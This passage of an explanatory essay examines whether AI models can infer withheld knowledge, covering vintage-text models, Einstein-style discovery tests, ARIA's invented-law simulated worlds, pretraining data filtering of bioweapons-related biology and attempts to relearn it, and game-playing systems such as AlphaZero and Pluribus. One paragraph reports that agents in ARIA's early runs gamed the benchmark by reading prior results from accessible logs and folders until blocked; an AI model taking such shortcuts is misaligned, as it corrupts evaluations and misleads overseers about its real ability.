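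One way to look for leaks is to measure how well a model predicts text about later things, in bits per byte, where a higher number means a worse prediction. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) applied this to a Polish model trained only on texts from before 1918. The model averaged 0.89 bits per byte on terms from its own period and 3.95 on modern terms. Bielik, a modern Polish model, scored 1.39 on the period terms and 1.26 on the modern ones. The pre-1918 model also scored about 4 on 14 words that its makers had never used as filters, including "radar", "nylon" and "laser".

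This is good evidence that most of the later vocabulary is missing, but weaker evidence that one crucial idea is. A stray paragraph about curved spacetime would hardly change an average over thousands of words, but it could reveal the answer to an Einstein test.

### Too few facts or too small a model

Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the writer Adam Mastroianni, who is pessimistic about what such models can do. He imagines asking a super-smart AI in ancient Greece, which has absorbed all human knowledge, how to land on the moon. It replies that this is impossible because the moon is a god. The example confuses poor judgement with missing information. An AI that had read everything would know that Anaxagoras thought the moon was made of earth, so repeating the majority view would be a failure of judgement. But even a brilliant AI would have lacked nearly all the measurements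 and materials science that a rocket engineer needs.

Third, current vintage models often fail because they aren't very capable. Luo and colleagues tested several of them on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams, where random guessing gets about 25% right.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% |
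| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

Some of these questions involve later science, which partly explains the low scores. But a model that does no better than guessing on school science will not discover general relativity, whatever facts it has. Vintage models don't score highest even on knowledge of the past. On *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for representing earlier periods, recent reasoning models scored above 90% on fill-in-the-blank and knowledge tasks, while talkie struggled with many of the fill-in-the-blank tasks when it had to write its own answers.

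Larger vintage models would help separate the effect of size from the effect of missing facts. In April, Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, by the summer. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest historically bounded models. TypewriterLM, from June, and the Polish models, from October, are smaller.

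There may also be too little old text to train much more capable models with present methods. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model was nowhere near inventing general relativity, and a cutoff of 1911 would leave even less text. Models learn facts and reasoning from the same text, so removing most of it leaves them with fewer facts and weaker reasoning. Einstein developed general relativity after reading far less, so if a model failed Hassabis's test, it might be because it learns inefficiently rather than because it lacks facts about physics.

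The training texts may also contain too little physics. Talkie's text is mostly English, while Einstein published his early papers on relativity in German. TypewriterLM's collection has 54 billion tokens, of which 70 million (0.13%) are in its dedicated set of scientific papers, although many of the books also cover science. A fair test would require training on the relevant physics in every language it was written in.

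### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, has come closest to trying the Einstein test. Hla trained a model, Machina Mirabilis, on texts from before 1900 and looked in its answers for quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. This appears to be the model that Luo and colleagues list as GPT-1900. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes the results, drawing on a report in *Nature*.

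Hla's prompts described phenomena that physicists of the time could observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. They also included Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. The model mostly failed, often by imitating the style of old physics writing without connecting the ideas. Its best-known answer, about the photoelectric effect, was that light breaks up into a large number of mutually independent pulses.

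This resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in separate packets of energy. But Einstein also specified that each packet's energy is proportional to the light's frequency, which explains the effect and makes the idea testable. The model may also have seen a similar phrase in its training texts, since George Stokes and others had proposed in the 1890s that X-rays consist of irregular pulses.

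A reader in 2026 also knows which answers to take seriously. If a model gives 1,000 different answers and a physicist picks out the one that sounds like quantum theory, the choice can supply up to log₂1,000, or about 10, bits of information from 20th-century physics. To count as a discovery, the answer would have to stand out to someone who didn't know the later physics, because the model either returned to it and developed it or drew a correct prediction from it. Hla's model did neither, so its answer looks more like a lucky phrase than a rediscovery.

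The elevator prompt has a similar problem, because it already contains the idea that Einstein called the happiest thought of his life. The model only has to work out the consequences.

### Zahavy's argument about the "jump"

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind considers whether a better model could have had that thought. Zahavy distinguishes three kinds of inference, following the philosopher Charles Peirce. Someone who knows that all the beans in a bag are white, and that a certain bean came from it, can deduce that the bean is white. Someone who draws many beans from the bag and finds them all white can conclude by induction that the rest are white. Someone who finds a white bean on the table might guess that it came from the bag. This guess is abduction, the invention of an explanation. Zahavy extends abduction to include inventing new rules.

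Zahavy argues that large language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but "structurally incapable" of the abduction that led to general relativity.

1. Induction needs data that existing theories get wrong. Newton's theory of gravity got almost everything right. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all bodies equally.
2. The one known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, and astronomers blamed it on an undiscovered planet, which they named Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, or would have patched Newton's theory with another planet.
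3. Deduction only draws conclusions from axioms, so it can't supply the axioms.
4. Einstein supplied them by imagining what a person would feel in free fall or in an accelerating elevator. A language model has no such experience to draw on.

Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly carry out the later stages, deriving general relativity from Einstein's physical assumptions. It might also have avoided a mistake that took two years to correct. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but abandoned them because they wrongly believed that the equations failed to reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity.

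Hassabis's test uses a 1911 cutoff, but Einstein had published his idea about acceleration and gravity by 1907. The model could therefore read about the "jump" and would need to do only the part that Zahavy considers plausible for a machine. A cutoff before 1907 would test Zahavy's claim better.

The claim about missing data is partly right. Mercury's unexplained drift of 43 arcseconds a century is only about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, or one part in 12 million of a full circle. It is hard to see how anyone could infer curved spacetime from that number, but it is a very good test of a theory that someone has already written down. If a hidden planet could have caused any drift from 0 to 100 arcseconds with equal probability, the chance of a value within one arcsecond of 43 would be 2%. General relativity predicts a value in that range, so the observation would favour relativity by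 50 to 1. As Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out, the theory produced the figure without any adjustment to make it fit.

The fourth step of Zahavy's argument is about information. If a model fails because it doesn't know what falling feels like, it lacks facts, and better reasoning may not fix that. Zahavy proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, for instance by cutting an elevator's cable and seeing what happens. But it isn't clear that a thinker needs the sensation, and Zahavy doesn't show that a description is insufficient. A language model can read in one sentence that a falling person's tools float beside them.

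A result from Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, gives Zahavy stronger support. According to 张, Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model data from many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's mechanics. The model produced a different law of gravity for each system, all of them wrong, instead of the single law behind them. It had plenty of data, and a physicist could have found a common law in it, so the model failed to reason well from the facts available.

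Mullainathan does think AI can have new ideas, however. In May 2026 an AI system refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called this a real conceptual advance because the system introduced some small new abstractions, though it also combined ideas already in the literature. Such advances are easier in mathematics, where a proof can confirm them without new observations.

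### Guessing truths that nobody has written down

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, also treat discovery as abduction, but they find that language models can do some of it. Their theory starts from "monofacts", facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If *N* documents each contain one fact, the monofact rate is

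$$\hat\mu = \frac{\text{number of facts seen exactly once}}{N}$$

The number of facts that appear only once, divided by the number of documents, estimates the probability that the next document will contain a fact the model has never seen. If 100 facts appear only once in 1,000 documents, the estimate is 10%. The more facts appear only once, the more facts the collection has probably missed.

Most statements that a model has never seen are false. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore suppose that there is a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible without settling them, each with a probability of being true between *α* and *β*. For a model whose probabilities match the true frequencies, and with plenty of training documents, the expected share of its output that consists of discoveries is at most about

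$$\beta\hat\mu$$

With a monofact rate of 10% and *β* of one half, that is 5%. The model also produces falsehoods. If its guesses on the frontier are true with average probability *γ*, it makes *γ*/(1 − *γ*) discoveries for every falsehood there. That is one discovery per falsehood when *γ* is 1/2, and one for every nine falsehoods when *γ* is 1/10.

To test this, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and to propose DNA sequence changes that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. They counted an answer as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. Models whose training data contained more monofacts made more discoveries, and the variety of the data did not explain the difference. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models' probabilities less accurate.

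This is evidence against the broad claim that language models can only repeat what they have read. It is less relevant to general relativity, because a new chemical formula uses the same elements and notation as the old ones, whereas Einstein changed what physicists meant by space and time. A system that produces several falsehoods for every discovery also needs a way to tell them apart, which for questions about nature usually means an experiment.

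### Worlds with invented laws

In June 2026, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, set out to test AI systems' ability to experiment. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) introduces Albert, a system that Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha built to explore simulated worlds. The five worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect, and each has about five laws that differ completely from those on Earth.

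Invented laws avoid the main problem with vintage models, which is the need to remove facts from the training data. The laws don't exist outside the tests, so researchers can use the most capable models without limiting their training data. ARIA keeps the laws secret so that they don't end up in future training data. However, ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) raises the concern that if AI models help to write the worlds, they may produce laws that other AI models can easily guess.

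Albert consists of several copies of a language model with different jobs. An Explorer makes general observations. A Theorist then proposes hypotheses, some safe and some risky, with an experiment for each. A Director chooses which hypothesis to test, and a Technician carries out the experiment with the three to six instruments available in the world. The last three steps repeat until 24 hours have passed or the Director judges that Albert has found all the laws. When the record of experiments grows too long, a Chronicler condenses it.

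ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run. In the cause-and-effect world, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every relationship and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 missed one. In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found all five laws and Gemini found only two. Neither found more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics, and those worlds had some laws that no model found. ARIA also tested older models, starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found a large improvement over the previous six months.

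These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability. A model with a 30% chance of finding everything in a single run has a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three. ARIA also had no penalty for wrong laws, so a long list of guesses could in principle score as well as a correct theory. But it gave no credit for partly correct laws, and it is hard to guess five invented laws of chemistry by luck. The chemistry result is good evidence that a model can learn rules it has never read, at least in a small simulated world where it can observe everything.

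In some early runs, the agents tried to get the answers more easily by reading findings from previous runs in old logs or shared folders that ARIA had left accessible. ARIA had to block access to these, though it conceded that reading them was not irrational, since a sensible scientist would read the old lab notebooks first.

### Why choosing the experiment helps

An experimenter who chooses tests well can need far fewer of them. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses is true, and each test gives a reliable yes or no. If every test splits the remaining hypotheses in half, ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Testing the hypotheses one at a time takes about 512 tests on average. The first of these tests almost always gives a "no" and yields only about 0.011 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for a test that splits the hypotheses evenly.

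Passively recording a thousand more frames of the falling apple won't help to choose between the remaining hypotheses if they all predict the same frames. But an experimenter can create a situation in which the hypotheses make different predictions. The experiment produces new evidence, so this doesn't violate the data processing inequality.

Choosing which tests to run is an enormous advantage when the data otherwise available are repetitive, but a modest one when they are varied. Suppose a passive observer received random yes-or-no tests, each with an even chance of ruling out any given false hypothesis. Ten tests would leave one false hypothesis on average, and 20 would leave any false hypothesis in only about one case in a thousand. The observer would therefore need only about twice as many tests as someone who chose them.

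Errors increase the number of tests needed. If each test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, it provides at most 0.53 bits, so identifying one hypothesis among 1,024 with near certainty takes at least about 19 tests. Good tests are also hard to invent, because a scientist must think of the hypotheses before designing a test that splits them in half. If the true law is not among them, ten perfect tests will leave either a false law or none at all. This may be why some of ARIA's laws went undiscovered, although ARIA doesn't give the cause.

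In ARIA's second benchmark, Albert had to find the best mixture of 40 compounds. Each experiment lowered its score, so it also had to decide when to stop. Surprisingly, Albert did not automatically do much better when it could write its own optimization programs or remember good strategies from earlier runs. The programs sometimes helped, but sometimes led to long debugging sessions.

An experiment in a simulation takes some computing time, whereas measuring how starlight bends near the Sun required a total eclipse. The astronomer Erwin Freundlich travelled to Crimea to photograph one in August 1914, but the First World War had just begun and the Russians interned him. This was lucky for Einstein, whose prediction at the time was only half the correct value. Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues made the measurement in 1919.

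## Language models with chosen facts removed from training

A vintage model is trained without most of the available text, not just without the later facts, so it also reasons less well. Data filtering withholds facts more precisely. Developers find the documents on one subject and remove them before training. If the model then does badly on that subject but does as well on others as a model trained on all the documents, the developers have removed information without removing much intelligence.

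Developers use filtering mainly to keep models from learning about biological and chemical weapons. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of an open-weight model in 2025, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). AI companies reveal few details about their filtering, and most of the evidence comes from published experiments on smaller models.

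### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted to withhold specialist biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A program first searched every document for a list of technical terms. More than 90% contained fewer than two of them and stayed in the training data. A small language model could then read the remaining documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training.

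The "strong" filter skipped the second step and dropped every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the collection. The "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens but used the second step for the last 50 billion.

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions with four answers. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard version of this test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a harder version, in which the model never saw the four answers together and the researchers checked which one it gave the highest probability.

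| Model | Withheld biology, answers shown | Withheld biology, answers not shown | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing scores 25% on all three tests. On the harder version, models trained with either filter showed almost none of the knowledge the unfiltered model had learned. When the answer choices were shown, the filtered models still beat chance by about 10 percentage points, perhaps because they had learned tricks for multiple-choice tests. General knowledge hardly changed, even though filtering removed a twelfth of the documents.

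The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using 305 million tokens of papers from the same source as the test questions. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. This was a fairly light attack, since it used only about 0.06% as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two processors. Obtaining the papers may be harder, because the test and the collection of papers cost their makers more than $200,000. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account by the research group that led the work, therefore claims that filtering resists retraining, but not that it can withstand any amount.

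For comparison, the researchers applied "circuit breaking" to the unfiltered model. This method trains a finished model to scramble its processing of a subject. The resulting model initially scored about as low as the filtered models. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles restored its knowledge of the biology, but the same articles taught the filtered models none of it. The circuit-broken model still contained the facts, which the filtered models had never learned.

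Finally, the researchers wrote 1,000 new questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models scored near chance without the summaries but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them, so they could use facts they hadn't learned in training. However, the test mostly measures reading, because the researchers wanted questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the summary. It doesn't show that a filtered model could use unfamiliar biology in a long project.

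### Other filters and other subjects

Anthropic had less success in the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to score every training document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those that scored above a threshold. A model trained on the remaining documents had 30.8% accuracy on the withheld subject, compared with 33.7% without filtering. Guessing gets 25%, so the filter removed only a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Scores on other subjects did not drop significantly.

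The hard part may have been recognizing which documents to remove. Chen and colleagues tested several methods on artificial examples, and the most accurate used a much larger model. But when they added the larger model as a second check on real training data, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the withheld subject, apparently because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

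Information about a subject can also appear in documents about other things. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual words and phrases from the training data. They removed medical text, as a harmless stand-in for something dangerous, and tried to keep biology.

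The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on questions from two medical exams. It did slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology and no worse on other subjects. When asked about health, one filtered model said that a combination of factors, such as a red eye, can cause a red eye. An unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 of the computing to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. Removing whole documents had a weaker effect, and an unfiltered model needed about 1/30 of the computing to match the result. Both filters worked better on larger models.

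The models could still recognize medicine as a subject. After the researchers trained them to refuse health questions, the models with medical words removed from their training data refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more questions on other subjects. McCarthy and Hayes required an intelligent system to notice when it lacks a fact. These models had some of this ability, though they needed extra training to act on it.

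A developer can also make the missing facts harder to relearn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with an unfiltered model at 1 billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as much medical text as one trained normally on the filtered text.

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, withheld facts about almost everyone and everything with a name. They replaced names throughout the training text with labels such as PERSON184, using new labels in each document. Their model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens of text. Without seeing the passages, it answered 1.9% of the questions on a reading test, against 27.5% for a normal model. With the passages, it answered 56.7%, against 49.8% for the normal model.

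The first result follows partly from the test's design, because the researchers also replaced the names in the questions, and nobody can say where PERSON184 was born without more information. The second result is more interesting because it suggests that a model can become better at using the facts it is given when it has fewer of its own. When the researchers gave both kinds of model a search tool, the one trained without names also used it more often, on 56% of questions in one test compared with 41% for the other. But the largest models in the study had 3 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each model further on every task before testing it.

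### What chess games reveal about check

All of these models are small, and the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* got less than half of the general knowledge questions right. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the text that remains. Marosi and Antal (2026) tested this with chess in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained models only on lists of moves from games in which no king was ever in check, or under attack. A player in check has to respond to the threat at once, but the training games contained no examples of this.

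The researchers then showed these models games that reached a first check. In 65% to 68% of games, the legal reply the models ranked highest was the one the human had played. For models trained on all kinds of games, the figure was 68% to 71%. Ordinary games contain a lot of indirect evidence about check, since players never move a king onto an attacked square or expose it to attack.

But a model can choose well among legal replies without knowing that the others are illegal. In a related experiment, a model was trained on chess games but not on predicting the replies to checks. It gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normal model. When the researchers restored this training, the model corrected most of the error with less than 1% of the examples a new model would need. Its ranking of the legal replies didn't change. The other positions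 had already taught it nearly everything it needed except one short rule, that a player in check must get out of it.

Marosi and Antal also found a formula for filters that miss some examples. Let *f* be the share of examples that remain. For models that predict other positions equally well, the odds of a legal reply to check are

$$\text{odds}(f) = f \times \text{odds}(1) + (1-f) \times \text{odds}(0)$$

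Suppose the odds of a correct answer are 20 to 1 (about 95%) with all the examples and 1 to 1 (50%) with none. If a filter misses a tenth of the examples, the odds are 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 to 1, or about 74%. Those missed examples restore more than half of the lost accuracy, which is a good reason to filter too much rather than too little. The formula was accurate for check and for the capitals of countries, but the researchers had to adjust it for other skills.

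As models improved, those trained without examples of a skill fell further behind unfiltered models on that skill, which fits Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works better at scale. But they also needed less data to catch up. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with 97% of the text about the programming language Rust removed predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. It made up half of this gap with 2.1% of the training that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, where the attackers used a much smaller share of the original training text.

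### Naming a city from its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could state a fact that none of its new training examples contained. They gave code names such as "City 50337" to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city. Each example gave a distance or compass direction, in most cases between the code-named city and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. The distances contained random errors of up to 200 kilometres.

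When asked which city a code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning. It could also combine the answer with facts it had learned earlier. When asked to pick a common food in City 50337 from five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, it gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

The data contained far more information than the task required. Three exact distances are usually enough to locate a point on the globe, and hundreds of inexact ones can also be enough because their errors average out. The model's wrong answers therefore came from weak inference, not missing information. For example, when the hidden city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even after the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities, because its prior for the more famous city was too strong.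 The researchers chose five very well-known cities to avoid this problem, so the model would probably score below 56% on cities in general.

Other tasks gave mixed results. After seeing only inputs and outputs, GPT-3.5 could write down simple functions such as *x* + 14, but it struggled with more complicated ones. It did poorly when the examples came from two unnamed functions and it had to identify both. In another task, the researchers trained some models on flips of a coin that landed on one side 70% of the time and others on flips of an 80% coin. Every model rated the 80% coin as the more likely of the two, but the models trained on it gave it a higher probability. From that difference, the researchers could tell which coin 22 of the 24 models had been trained on.

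GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both, and its typical error in predicting distances was about 180 kilometres, compared with 280 for GPT-3.5. Later work extended the result to facts about the models themselves. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a finding by Betley and colleagues that language models can infer the behaviour they are being trained to display. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are far weaker than the models of 2026, so the success rates from 2024 are a poor guide to what a current model could infer.

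### When a withheld fact stays withheld

Whether a model can recover a fact depends first on how much the remaining text implies about it. A friend's hotel room number is easy to withhold because hardly anything else narrows it down. The location of Paris is very hard to withhold because every distance, flight time and train timetable that mentions the city is a clue. Most scientific facts fall in between. A measured value may appear in only a few papers, while a general principle affects the results of thousands of experiments. More capable models will recover more of the implied facts.

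The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering training data seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower kinds of behaviour. This may be because, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, a model needs precise facts to answer a specialist question but not to produce toxic language. It can learn the words and grammar needed for an insult from ordinary text.

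The other condition is that the model can't look the fact up. In the open-book test, a single summary in the prompt undid most of the effect of filtering. A search engine could supply such summaries for any published fact, if the model finds the right page. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search engine could also find the fact without the model. They see an advantage in lookup for a company that runs its own model, because the company could leave dual-use biology out of training and give only trusted users a version connected to a database on the subject.

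## Chess, poker and Diplomacy: playing opponents never studied

Marosi and Antal's chess models learned from records of games without being told the rules. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules. It learned by playing against itself, at first choosing moves at random, and after about four hours of training it was better than Stockfish, a champion chess program.

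*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. A neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. A search then uses the rules to simulate what would follow from the most promising moves. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 of these simulations before every move. The training program then adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. Each improvement to the network also improved the searches that followed, and training continued for nine hours and 44 million games.

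Stockfish relied on features of chess positions that human experts had selected and tuned. In a 100-game match against Stockfish at one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a longer match of 1,000 games, in which each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of those games and lost six. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, so its advantage was in judging which positions were worth examining.

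The rules are enough to play chess well because both players see the whole board and the rules determine the position after every move. In principle, a player could work backwards from the final positions to find the best move in every earlier one. That would take far too much computing, but AlphaZero's training approximates it. AlphaZero has no information about its opponent's plans, but this matters little, because a move that holds up against the best reply also holds up against every other reply.

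During training, AlphaZero also found the 12 most popular human openings by itself. Players had taken centuries to work these out, but the openings were results of reasoning, like theorems, and AlphaZero could do the reasoning again. This took a lot of computing, with 5,000 specialized processors generating its practice games.

### Equilibrium strategies

Poker players can't see each other's cards, so they can't work backwards in the same way. They also have to avoid revealing their own cards by how they bet. If a player bets only with strong hands, everyone else will fold.

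Suppose the pot holds $100 on the last round and a player bets another $100, either with a hand that is sure to win or as a bluff with a worthless one. The opponent can fold or call, and calling risks $100 to win $200. If a third of these bets are bluffs, calling wins $200 one time in three and loses $100 two times in three, so on average it earns nothing, the same as folding. The opponent should always fold if the player bluffs less often than this, and always call if the player bluffs more often. The player can calculate the right proportion without knowing anything about the opponent.

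Bluffing at this rate is part of an equilibrium strategy. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Two-player poker is also zero-sum, meaning that one player wins exactly what the other loses. If the opponent can't gain by deviating from the equilibrium, no deviation can make the equilibrium player worse off. Write *u(σ\*,τ)* for the average winnings of an equilibrium strategy *σ\** against any strategy *τ*. Then

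$$u(\sigma^*,\tau) \ge v \quad \text{for every } \tau$$

where *v*, the value of the game, is the average result when both sides play an equilibrium. If the players take turns in each seat, *v* is zero, and the equilibrium player at least breaks even on average against anyone. Finding the strategy takes only the rules and a lot of calculation.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random a third of the time. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss −1, and suppose the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Equilibrium play earns 0 per round. The best response, meaning the strategy that does best against this opponent, is to play paper every time. It earns

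$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times 0 + \tfrac14 \times (-1) = 0.25$$

Knowing the opponent is therefore worth 0.25 per round. (This is exactly the value of information for a player who knows that the opponent favours one move in this way but thinks each of the three equally likely.)

A player could learn the opponent's habits by watching, but slowly. Each round provides on average only about 0.085 bits of evidence that the opponent favours rock rather than choosing evenly, so a player starting from even odds needs about 50 rounds to reach odds of 20 to 1.

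Equilibrium play never wins at rock-paper-scissors in the long run, because every move does equally well against it. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* explains that poker is different because players can make real mistakes. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, "feather", that lost to the other three. An equilibrium player would never use it. An opponent who used it a tenth of the time would lose an average of 0.1 points per round, even if the equilibrium player never noticed the habit. Poker has a great many losing moves like this, and most are much harder to recognize.

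### Libratus and Pluribus

Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, far too many to calculate its equilibrium exactly. Tuomas Sandholm and his students at Carnegie Mellon University built a series of programs to approximate it. One of them, Claudico, lost to professionals, and Communications of the ACM reports that the team scrapped it and started over. Brown and Sandholm describe its replacement, Libratus, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*.

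Libratus calculated its basic strategy by playing simulated hands against itself. For each action it kept a running total of "regret", which measures how much better it would have done by choosing that action. In the simplest version of this method, the player chooses action *a* with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{\max(0, R(a))}{\sum_b \max(0, R(b))}$$

where *R(a)* is the regret for *a*. Suppose a beginner at rock-paper-scissors plays rock against paper and loses 1. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1, and scissors would have won, so its regret is 2. The beginner next plays scissors with probability 2/3 and paper with probability 1/3. This is an overreaction, but if both players keep using the method, their average strategies approach an equilibrium.

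In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals who specialized in two-player poker. It won an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand, the big blind being the forced bet that sets the stakes. A player who folded every hand would lose 750 thousandths per hand. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 40 thousandths and makes luck a very unlikely explanation. Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

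Libratus used no records of human play and mostly did not look for mistakes in its opponents' strategies, but it did use some information about them. Its basic strategy covered only certain bet sizes, so each night it calculated responses to some of the other sizes that the professionals had used most. Brown and Sandholm point out that these additions work against all opponents. The only information Libratus needed from the professionals was which bets exposed weaknesses in its own strategy.

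Libratus also found good strategies that people had missed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that Libratus made aggressive "overbets" (bets larger than the pot), which were not part of top-level play at the time.

More calculation made a large difference even with the same information. Using only its basic strategy, Libratus lost to an earlier champion program by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a 95% margin of error of 15. When it also worked out a more detailed strategy for each situation as it arose, it won by 63, with a margin of error of 28.

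Pluribus, from 2019, plays the six-player game. Brown and Sandholm tested it against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In one format, a single copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In the other, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies. Pluribus won 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15.

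This is weaker evidence than the Libratus result. The two-sided 95% confidence interval for the first format runs from about −1 to 97, which barely includes zero, and Brown and Sandholm's one-tailed test gives a p-value of 0.028. But the second format independently favored Pluribus too. The professionals in the first format also had more information than Pluribus. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could study one another's habits and those of Pluribus, while Pluribus played a fixed strategy and learned nothing about them. Calculating its basic strategy would have cost about $144 at the cloud computing prices of the time.

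### Stratego and the state of play in 2026

A hold'em player has one of 1,326 possible hands, so identifying it takes at most about 10 bits. In Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, there are more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 110 bits. The methods behind the poker programs need too much computation when this much information is hidden, and human players stayed ahead of Stratego programs until 2025.

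*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a system that learned Stratego entirely by playing against itself. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player of all time, and won 15, drew four and lost one. The researchers spread the games over three weeks and told Niemeijer that the system would not adapt, which gave him a chance to find a weakness and keep using it. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

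Ataraxos guesses what the opponent's hidden pieces are, using a network trained on its own practice games, in which the training program could see both sides' pieces. Against Niemeijer, it was in effect guessing which pieces it would have had if it had made his moves. This worked well enough to beat him, although the guesses took no account of his habits.

Such systems have also become cheap to train. Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained in seven days on four graphics processors to play an online war game in which players see only part of the map. It beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 games to 18. In two-player games that a computer can simulate quickly, not knowing the opponent is no longer much of an obstacle to beating the best humans.

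### Exploiting a weakness

Lisý, one of the developers of the Generals.io agent, notes that systems close to equilibrium tend to beat weak opponents by only a small margin. A best response would win more, but only if the player has judged the opponent correctly.

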